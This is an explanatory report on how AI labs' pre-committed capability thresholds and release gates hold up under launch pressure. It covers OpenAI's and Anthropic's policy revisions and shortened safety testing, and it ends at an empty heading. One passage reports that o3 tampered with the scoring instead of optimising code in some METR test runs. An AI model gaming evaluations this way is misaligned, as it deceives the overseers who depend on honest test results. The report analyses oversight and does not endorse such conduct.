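# Pre-committed capability and safety milestones as constraints on frontier AI release timing

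## What baselines, thresholds and release gates are

Many companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability) have published rules about when they may release one. A typical rule names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the protections that must be in place before the company releases a model with that ability or, in some cases, trains it further. The first such policy dates from September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve companies.

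The companies wrote these rules before building the models the rules cover. By the time such a model is ready, the company has usually set a launch date, spent heavily on training and has impatient customers waiting. The people who must apply the rules also work for the company that wrote them. Other kinds of large projects have long faced the problem of keeping to a standard under this kind of pressure, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from project management.

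### Baselines, variance and change control

A plan becomes a baseline when someone with authority approves it and the organisation agrees to measure later work against it. The Project Management Institute (PMI, 2024), a professional association, adds that a baseline can change only through a formal procedure. Projects commonly keep separate baselines for scope (the work to do), schedule and cost. The difference between a baseline and actual results is called the variance.

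The formal procedure is called change control. Someone proposes a change, a named group accepts or rejects it, and the decision goes into a log. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and GAO's *The Change Process* cites the 2010 census as a successful example. The Census Bureau fixed its master schedule in May 2008, and senior managers afterwards approved about 300 changes to it. Even correcting a known mistake, such as a wrong link between two activities, needed their approval. GAO warns that without such a procedure, staff may keep revising the schedule to match their performance, so that it never shows when work is late.

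### A test plan that falls behind

Suppose a lab plans to run 40 safety evaluations in the ten weeks before a launch, four a week. By the end of week 5 it should have finished 20, but it has finished 12. The schedule variance is 12 − 20 = −8 evaluations. At the planned rate of four a week, the lab is two weeks behind schedule.

The schedule performance index is the ratio of work done to work planned, here 12/20 = 0.6. *Applications and extensions of the earned value analysis method* (Anbari, 2001) forecasts the finish by dividing the planned duration by this index, which gives 10/0.6, or about 17 weeks. The formula assumes only that the lab keeps its present pace of 2.4 evaluations a week, at which the remaining 28 would take nearly twelve more weeks. To launch on time, the lab would have to finish 5.6 a week, more than double its present pace.

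These numbers are crude because they count an overnight multiple-choice test and a month-long trial with human participants as one evaluation each. GAO's *Appendix III* accepts the method only where managers have split the work into well-defined tasks that they can measure objectively. The eight missing evaluations also may not affect the finish date. GAO's *Analyze Performance* advises analysts to check first whether the late work lies on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, because a delay elsewhere may not change that date. The index also becomes misleading near the end of a project. By week 15 the lab has done 36 evaluations against a planned 40, and the index has risen to 0.9. When the last evaluation is done, the index reaches 1.0, the same value as for a project that ran exactly to plan, even though this one finished almost seven weeks late. *The time dependence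 of CPI and SPI for software projects* describes this drift back to 1.0 as a standing criticism of the measure.

At week 5 the lab has four ways to respond. It can delay the launch until all 40 evaluations are done. It can cut the plan to 24 evaluations, the number it will have finished by week 10 at its present pace. It can keep the plan and the date and issue a waiver, a recorded decision to pass a gate even though its condition is not met. Or it can rebaseline, which means replacing the old plan with a new one that ends in week 17 and measuring progress against it.

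| Response | Launch | Evaluations done at launch | Variance reported straight after the decision | Variance reported at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip the launch | week 17 | 40 | −8 | 0, with the finish seven weeks past the baseline date |
| Cut the plan to 24 | week 10 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Waive the gate | week 10 | 24 | −8 | −16 |
| Rebaseline to week 17 | week 17 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The cut plan and the waiver both release the same model after the same 24 tests, but the cut plan has a variance of zero, while the waiver has a shortfall of 16 evaluations that someone signed off on. Slipping and rebaselining also lead to the same tests and the same launch week, but only the slipped launch is recorded as late. Someone who sees only the variance would therefore rank the lab that quietly dropped 16 tests above the lab that admitted to skipping them. An outsider needs the first baseline and the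 log of changes to it to tell these cases apart.

Wiping out the old variance is a normal part of rebaselining and need not be dishonest. GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* allows it because, once a project is hopelessly behind, the size of the old shortfall can hide new problems that managers could still fix, and a plan nobody believes in is no use as a guide. The guide also says that rebaselining should be rare, that a contract should typically be between 20 and 85 per cent complete, and that the benefit will probably be negligible with less than a year of work left. Our imaginary lab, with 30 per cent of its evaluations done and twelve weeks to go, would fail the last of these tests. GAO adds that frequent changes to a programme's baseline can make its managers look as if they are hiding its true performance.

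In practice, rebaselining has been common. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) surveyed the managers of 180 projects, drawn at random from the US government's 778 major computing projects, and almost all of them replied. About 48 per cent of the projects had been rebaselined at least once, and 51 per cent of those had been rebaselined at least twice. Managers most often cited changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55 per cent), followed by changes in funding (44 per cent). These are the managers' own explanations, so they don't establish how many of the new baselines served to cover an overrun. The checks on rebaselining were also weak. All 24 agencies had a policy on it, but none fully matched the practices that GAO recommends: stating when a new baseline is justified, describing how to build it, having it validated, putting it before management and documenting the decisions.

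### Where a gate can sit

A release gate is a decision point that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions. A lab can put gates at different points, because a frontier model goes through several stages, some overlapping, before its public release.

During pretraining, which can take months, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a human rater scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Staff then start using the model inside the company, often to write code or run experiments, while test teams measure its abilities and try to get past its safeguards. Finally, the company launches the model, often to a few customers first and then more widely. Some companies also publish the model's weights, the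 numbers that make up the trained system, and cannot recall them afterwards.

A company can put a gate before a large training run, at intervals during it, before internal use, or before launch. Most gates so far come before launch, but some come earlier. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards before release at one capability level and during development at a higher one. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies in its December 2025 edition, and conditions for halting development in eight.

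Choosing when to apply a gate involves a trade-off. Before a training run, the company has spent little and announced nothing, so it has little to lose by stopping, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Just before launch, the company has the test results but has the most to lose by stopping. A launch gate also does not address earlier dangers. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, so eleven of the twelve policies have rules on securing them.

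### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

Most of these gates are based on an if-then commitment, a rule of the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y". These commitments are appealing partly because people can agree to them even if they disagree about when a model will be able to do X. An executive who thinks X is decades away gives up almost nothing by signing, and a colleague who expects it next year gets the protection she wants.

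The "if" half needs a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability that triggers the safeguards when a model reaches it. Such thresholds are hard to define. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft rates a model "high" for weapons risk if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to a person of medium skill who is trying to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Assessors could disagree about what counts as "meaningful". Microsoft defends such qualitative wording by arguing that the science of risk assessment is young and needs flexibility. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which leave less room for disagreement but may measure the wrong thing. The "then" half ranges from filters against misuse to halting development, which is Meta's policy if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

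A summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, turned a practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later.

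Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to state the thresholds at which the company itself would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated, and how it would stay below them. In the extreme case, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes as a first.

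The promise not to develop at all is a strong one, but it leaves companies discretion at every stage. The commitments are voluntary. The signatories agreed to work with governments and others on the thresholds, but each company defines its own, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. There is also no common standard for these judgements, as METR noted in its March 2025 edition that no consensus exists on what level of risk is acceptable.

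### The argument for fixing a standard early

The case for writing the rule long before the launch has three premises, and each of them can fail on its own.

According to the first, the people who decide near a launch will want something different from what they, or their predecessors, wanted a year before. This may be a plain change of preference. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took the model case from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and live. He knows that once he hears them he will want to steer towards them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. A product team six weeks from a launch is in a similar position. The delay that looked acceptable on paper would now mean losing revenue and falling behind a competitor, and the risk it was meant to guard against is no more visible than before.

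The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem can arise even when nobody's preferences change. In one of their examples, a government wants no one to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people build anyway, protecting them becomes the best choice, even though the government's goals haven't changed. People foresee this, and they build. The plan was the best one when the government made it but not later, which economists call time inconsistency.

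The same reasoning applies to a lab roughly as follows. Management announces that it will delay any model whose safeguards are not ready. The safeguard team, the sales team and the investors all suspect that once the model exists and the money is spent, management will find it best to launch. So the safeguard work gets fewer people than it needs, the safeguards are late, and management faces the choice that everyone predicted. If people had believed the rule, they would have acted differently months earlier, and the rule might never have had to stop a launch. This argument is stronger than the one from temptation because it does not depend on anyone at the company being weak or greedy.

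The second premise is that the earlier judgement is better. People who write a rule early have no particular model to defend and no date to meet, but they also know less. Someone who sets a threshold two years ahead has to guess what the models will be like, which tests will still be informative and which safeguards will exist. If the guess is bad, holding to the rule means holding to a mistake, and a late decision made with the evidence in hand could be both more self-interested and more accurate. The premise is stronger for a rule such as "We will test for X before release and publish the result" than for a specific pass mark on a specific test, which goes out of date sooner.

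The third premise is that the company loses something by breaking the rule. Elster counts a decision as self-binding only if it sets off a process in the outside world that makes a later decision more likely. A published policy can meet this condition, unlike a private resolution, to the extent that employees, customers, journalists or regulators will react when the company departs from it. Let *G* be what the company gains by launching on its planned date with the condition unmet, and *B* what it loses by openly breaking its rule. The rule holds only while *B* is greater than *G*, and *G* tends to grow as the launch approaches and competitors release their own models.

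The standard objection is that a company can rewrite a promise it made only to itself, in a document it controls. The inequality therefore needs a third quantity, *R*, which is what the company would lose by changing the rule first and then launching in compliance with the new version. The rule restrains the company only if *G* is smaller than both *B* and *R*. *R* matters more because an amendment usually attracts less attention than a breach. Changing the rule is a form of rebaselining, like the census managers' changes to their schedule, but applied to a safety standard. If the company raises the threshold, a model that had crossed it no longer counts as having done so. When a standard is loosened in small steps over years, each with a reason, this is called goal drift. All twelve policies that METR surveyed include provisions for updating.

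Elster himself later had similar doubts. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he revised his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding, partly because the people who write them are often binding others, and partly because a constitution may be unable to bind anyone.

The objection holds for rules that a company can change privately and overnight. It is weaker for other rules because *R* can vary. A company can raise *R* by keeping old versions public, giving notice before a change takes effect, assigning approval to people who are not accountable for the launch, or reporting how a new model would have fared under the previous rule. Legislators can raise it further. For example, US law now requires the Defense Department to report cost growth against a programme's original baseline as well as its current one. But making *R* as high as possible would be unwise, because people know so little when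 they write early rules. A lab that discovers its threshold was badly drawn should be able to redraw it, and the log should show that it did so and whether a particular model was awaiting release approval at the time.

### A fixed date and a fixed standard

People use "milestone" to mean either a date or a condition to satisfy, and the two meanings lead to different launch decisions. The lab in the example launches in week 10 with 24 evaluations if it treats the date as fixed, or in week 17 if it treats the 40 evaluations as fixed.

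If the release date and the standard are both fixed, only the pace of work can change. GAO's guidance on late projects warns that extra staff and overtime cost money, that communication tends to break down when too many people work on one thing, and that long hours make people less efficient. It also describes how delay compresses the remaining tasks or stacks them up towards the end. Much of the safety testing in AI development happens at the end, because testers need a nearly finished model, so delays at every earlier stage cut into the time for it. When the date is fixed, the result is deadline pressure, a push to shorten, skip or reinterpret checks because the date is near. A fixed standard is supposed to withstand that pressure.

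A public deadline can still make an organisation do work that it would otherwise put off. Under the Seoul commitments, frameworks were due by the French summit, which took place in February 2025. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies. Its March 2025 edition covered twelve, and its December 2025 edition covered the same twelve companies. Some of the nine additions may have existed before the first survey, so the increase may overstate the deadline's effect, but the lack of further additions afterwards suggests that it had some. Ten of the sixteen original signatories are among the twelve. IBM and Samsung published documents that METR describes as similar but does not include in its comparison. A deadline of this sort gets a framework published but has little influence on its contents. xAI's entry in the March edition was still a draft, and it described thresholds and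 procedures that "could be used" to manage risk.

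## Release rules and shortened testing at OpenAI and Google, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. The framework listed four dangers to track: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research unaided. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both without and with its safeguards.

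OpenAI applied two rules to the second rating. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. A model whose dangerous abilities were rated high could therefore still be released if safeguards, such as limiting it to trusted customers, brought the rating down to medium. In OpenAI's example of the development rule, staff forecast that a model in training will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months, the chief executive agrees, and training stops until safeguards can keep the risk at high.

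OpenAI called the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework speculative and expected to refine them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought its critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it depended on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to practise resisting "the pressures of our business or our culture".

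### The High and Critical levels in version 2

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It dropped the low and medium levels, which the company said had played no part in running the system. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new route. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

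| Category | High: the model can | Safeguards required at High | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | security controls; protection against misuse before external release | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat from start to finish without human help |
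| Cybersecurity | automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful weaknesses automatically | security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or attack such targets in new ways from a general goal |
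| AI self-improvement | help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would | security controls | fully automate AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

In 2026, after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when the safeguards against misaligned models apply. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

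In all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a stricter promise than any at High, but OpenAI had not written the standard when it made the promise. It said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI therefore sets its own condition for resuming development. It must also recognise that it has reached Critical, which can be disputed. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts said that two OpenAI models that hacked another company may already have crossed that threshold.

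Version 2 was looser than the beta on biological weapons but stricter on cyber capabilities. In the beta, a model that could help anyone make a known biological weapon was rated Critical, and OpenAI had to reduce the risk before developing it further. Version 2 rates the same ability High, so OpenAI can continue development with security controls in place. For cyber, the beta rated a model Critical if it could find exploitable flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 lowered that threshold to finding them in many well-defended critical systems.

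OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Under the beta version, a high persuasion score could block a release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, and said it would now handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work, but they do not set a test that a model must pass before launch.

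OpenAI also gave the yearly drills lower priority, in favour of having testers continuously try to break its safeguards. The new testing may well find more technical weaknesses, but it gives managers no practice in responding to a bad result a few days before a launch.

### Who advises and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews each covered model. It receives a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The group can recommend release or ask for more testing, stronger safeguards, or a more limited launch. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

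The group cannot stop a launch, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and require reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. The arrangement in the beta was almost the same, except that the full board, rather than a committee, reviewed decisions.

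The chief executive is responsible for the launch date and also decides whether the model has met the conditions for release. An advantage is that the chief executive, unlike an advisory group, can order a delay across the whole company. But the board can reverse a launch only if it learns of a problem in time, and in the last days before a release it relies on the same hurried reports as everyone else.

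### The clause on rival releases

Unlike the beta, Version 2 has a provision for what competitors might do. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

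OpenAI's argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that its own release adds to what already exists. If a rival's model will help anyone make a known pathogen, a would-be attacker refused by OpenAI's model can use the rival's instead. Strict safeguards then provide less safety than before, while biologists with honest questions still get refusals. A company without such a clause might also respond to the same pressure by rewriting its whole policy, which would be harder to undo.

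The conditions are weaker than they look, though. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50, OpenAI could drop to 51 and still meet the requirement to be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and that condition is easiest to meet once the rival's model is already widely available. OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition is met, without needing any outsider to agree. The clause also sets no deadline for the public admission, so it does not clearly require one before the launch.

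The clause works as a waiver written in advance. OpenAI could release a model under lowered safeguards without breaking or amending its rule, so it would avoid most of the consequences of doing either. Of the clause's conditions, the public admission does most to preserve a constraint, because it leaves a record that the standard changed and why. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, listed all of these conditions except information sharing.

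### One week for GPT-4o

The beta had its first big test five months after publication, with the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, three unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. According to the story, the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

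A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking for the company but also unnamed, confirmed the three people's central claim that the evaluations took place in a single week. He said the week was enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

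The two sides disagree about whether the week was adequate, and the public evidence does not settle it. Staff had expected the model to pass. The team had held dry runs in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February, before the GPT-4o tests, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates.

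The preparedness team also had a fallback. In April it agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This is a sensible way to keep both the launch date and the safety standard. A bad result is much easier to act on when the company can switch models instead of canceling the event. But the fallback works only if the tests find the problem, and one week of testing would have missed a dangerous ability that takes three weeks to uncover.

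### Days for o3, months for GPT-4

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published version 2, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. It based the story on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gave the period as sometimes less than a week and quoted a current tester who called it "reckless". Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, described the change as a cut from months to days.

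The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported six months of testing for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and days for o3, a new model trained to reason at length before answering. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* gave the GPT-4 figure as "up to" six months and cited a source who said that testers had found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI itself said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, but the other figures come from unnamed people.

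The six months spent making GPT-4 safer included retraining it and building filters, while the days given for o3 seem to refer to evaluation alone. Testers also had much less experience in 2022, when the work on GPT-4 began. The gap is still large, since a team would have to work about 26 times as fast to fit 180 days of testing into seven.

OpenAI defended its shorter testing by saying that automated tests had made it much faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can plausibly save a lot of time on a set of several thousand questions. It saves less on a trial in which biologists try to use the model in a laboratory, or on the slow search for prompts that reveal an ability nobody has yet seen.

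The Financial Times's sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to test whether a fine-tuned version of a model could help with biological weapons but, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, had run such tests only on older, less capable models. Fine-tuning is extra training, and testing a fine-tuned model helps show what an attacker might get out of the model after adapting it. OpenAI answered that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. The sources also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and then released a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

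OpenAI documented some of this itself. In its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, a public account of the models' tests and risks, OpenAI reported that METR had evaluated earlier checkpoints over 15 days and that outside assessors also received the final launch candidates. Fifteen days is longer than "days" might suggest, but much shorter than six months. METR still found worrying behavior in that time. In 5 of 24 runs of one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring instead.

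METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. But it said that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR wanted tests during development too, and checks on whether models hide what they can do, neither of which more days before launch would have provided.

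OpenAI's advisory group concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category. They were the first models OpenAI launched under version 2, which it had published the day before. Because the rules changed so soon before the launch, an outsider would want to know how o3 would have scored under the beta, particularly on persuasion, which was no longer a tracked category.

### Thresholds without a testing period

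If OpenAI's account is right, it followed its framework both times. Neither version sets a minimum testing period. The beta called for evaluations "as often as needed", including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Version 2 requires a set of automated tests on every covered model before release. Experts do slower studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives, when the advisory group asks for them. A company can therefore comply even if it runs every required test in a week and sends the group its reports on the last day.

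The lab in the earlier example fell behind because it completed too few evaluations. It could have completed all 40 planned evaluations by spending a quarter of the time on each, and its report would then have shown a variance of zero.

Shortened tests are also more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model lacks, because testers have to find an ability before they can report it. OpenAI acknowledged that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet if the automated tests stay below their warning levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. Rushed testing therefore makes a model more likely to pass, even if no one changes the threshold.

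Shortening testing also carries little risk for the company. A company that cuts testing from two months to one week has neither broken nor amended its rule, and outsiders may learn of the cut only if employees talk to a newspaper, as happened in both of these cases.

Version 2 has some rules meant to prevent superficial testing. OpenAI commits to test a model at its strongest settings, in a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and with the best available software for helping it carry out tasks. It also promises to start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. These rules concern the quality of a test, which matters more than its length, but good testing takes time and OpenAI decides how much is enough. OpenAI presented the automated tests as a way to keep up with more frequent releases, so the pace of releases shaped the testing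 as well as being shaped by it.

A fixed minimum testing period would also have problems. Sixty days with two testers could be worse than ten days with fifty, and a company could start counting from an early checkpoint that barely resembles the final model. A better rule might count from the day testers receive the launch candidate, reserve some days for the advisory group to read the results, and require the company to publish both numbers. OpenAI promised in 2024 to allow more time, but when it rewrote its framework nine months later, it included no minimum number of days.

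### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing documents

At Google, the public complaint was about disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which normally describes a model's tests and limits. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that Google wanted feedback from a limited launch, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. She also said that Google had already tested the model for safety.

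Critics pointed out that Google had promised to publish this kind of information. In 2023, it and other companies had promised the White House that they would report on the abilities and limits of significant new models, and at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it applied its framework. The label "experimental" also fitted the launch poorly, because within days Google had offered the model to users of its free Gemini app.

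Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. AI policy specialists called it thin and noted that it gave no results under Google's own framework for dangerous capabilities. The documented failing is that people used the model for weeks while nobody outside the company could check its assurance. This does not show that Google skipped or shortened its tests. OpenAI had also published its system card for GPT-4o late, in August 2024, almost three months after the launch.

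The defence depends on what counts as a release. If a company publishes its evidence only at "general availability", it can let millions of people use a model first and decide for itself when to declare general availability. A requirement tied to the number of users, or to the first day members of the public can use the model, would make this harder.

### A release that OpenAI postponed

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would postpone its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, which it had planned to release the following week. He did not say how long the delay would last. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back once it had published them. The company had already delayed the launch once, in June, citing unexpected research progress.

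OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August. It reported that it had fine-tuned the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a capable attacker might, and that even this version did not reach High. Version 2 says testers should match the access an attacker would have, and gives fine-tuning as the example for a model whose weights OpenAI will release. OpenAI had defended the absence of a fine-tuning requirement in April, but it ran these tests in the summer, when Version 2 called for them.

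The case shows that OpenAI did not always keep to a published release date. It is weaker evidence that the framework required the delay, because Altman presented the delay as the company's choice and did not report a failed test. Waiting three weeks also probably cost OpenAI less than holding back a new version of ChatGPT would have, because a model that anyone can download for free brings in little direct revenue. A mistake would also have been permanent, whereas OpenAI can add filters to a model on its own servers or withdraw it.

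## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of changes since the first version, so outsiders can see when a rule became stricter or looser and which model was close to release at the time.

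### The 2023 policy

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 covered Anthropic's models at the time. ASL-3 set stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of model weights, for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what such models would need. It promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, so the ASL-4 tests were due no later than the first ASL-3 model.

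Staff had to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests also had to ensure that a model that passed would need at least six times its effective compute to reach the next level of danger. If a model passed with the smallest permitted margin, it would still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) short of that level when fourfold growth triggered the next test.

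Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have to stop if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later summarised that policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did.

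*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception to Anthropic's restrictions through the early versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, set a much lower bar, allowing Anthropic to loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. OpenAI added its own clause on rivals six months later.

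### Lapses and revisions, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of policy updates. Its entry for October 2024, when version 2.0 came out, lists four ways the company had fallen short of the first version.

| Requirement in the first version | What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | One round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
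| Test autonomy with the placeholder tasks named in the policy | Staff used other tasks without updating the policy | Clarified the rule |
| Draw out what a model can really do | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step | Began to track such gaps |
| Leave a sixfold margin | Staff did not design the tests in one domain to establish it | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |

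Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. Leaving out techniques is more serious because, like shortening tests, it can make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had missed much. Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, since the public learned of OpenAI's shortened tests only because employees talked to newspapers.

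In three of the four cases, though, Anthropic also rewrote the rule it had missed. It explained that the three-month deadline had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody yet knew how to measure an exact margin. These may be good reasons, but the changes still had the effect of rebaselining, because Anthropic was no longer late under version 2.0.

Version 2.0 also changed some thresholds. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, this ability would only prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to think the level it first chose was not dangerous enough to justify ASL-3. The new version added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research.

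*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, ended Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in advance. The company had previously committed to defining the tests for each level before it reached the one below. It now argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also described two further thresholds above ASL-3, one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. On its updates page, Anthropic called version 2.1 a set of minor updates and mentioned the new promise, but readers had to open the policy's own log to learn which commitment it replaced.

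Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It changed a footnote on security. The ASL-3 standard had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working under a state's influence, but the new footnote excluded insiders who met either condition. Anthropic could now meet the standard without being able to stop a highly sophisticated employee from stealing the weights.

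Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through someone stealing the weights, which few employees would be able to do. The argument is reasonable, but a single employee who published the weights would permanently give everyone an unguarded model.

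The timing is harder to defend. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, has said that staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. He thinks this would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the lower standard. By his account, a model was about to launch when the company settled the disagreement by choosing the only interpretation of its rule that it could comply with.

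### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

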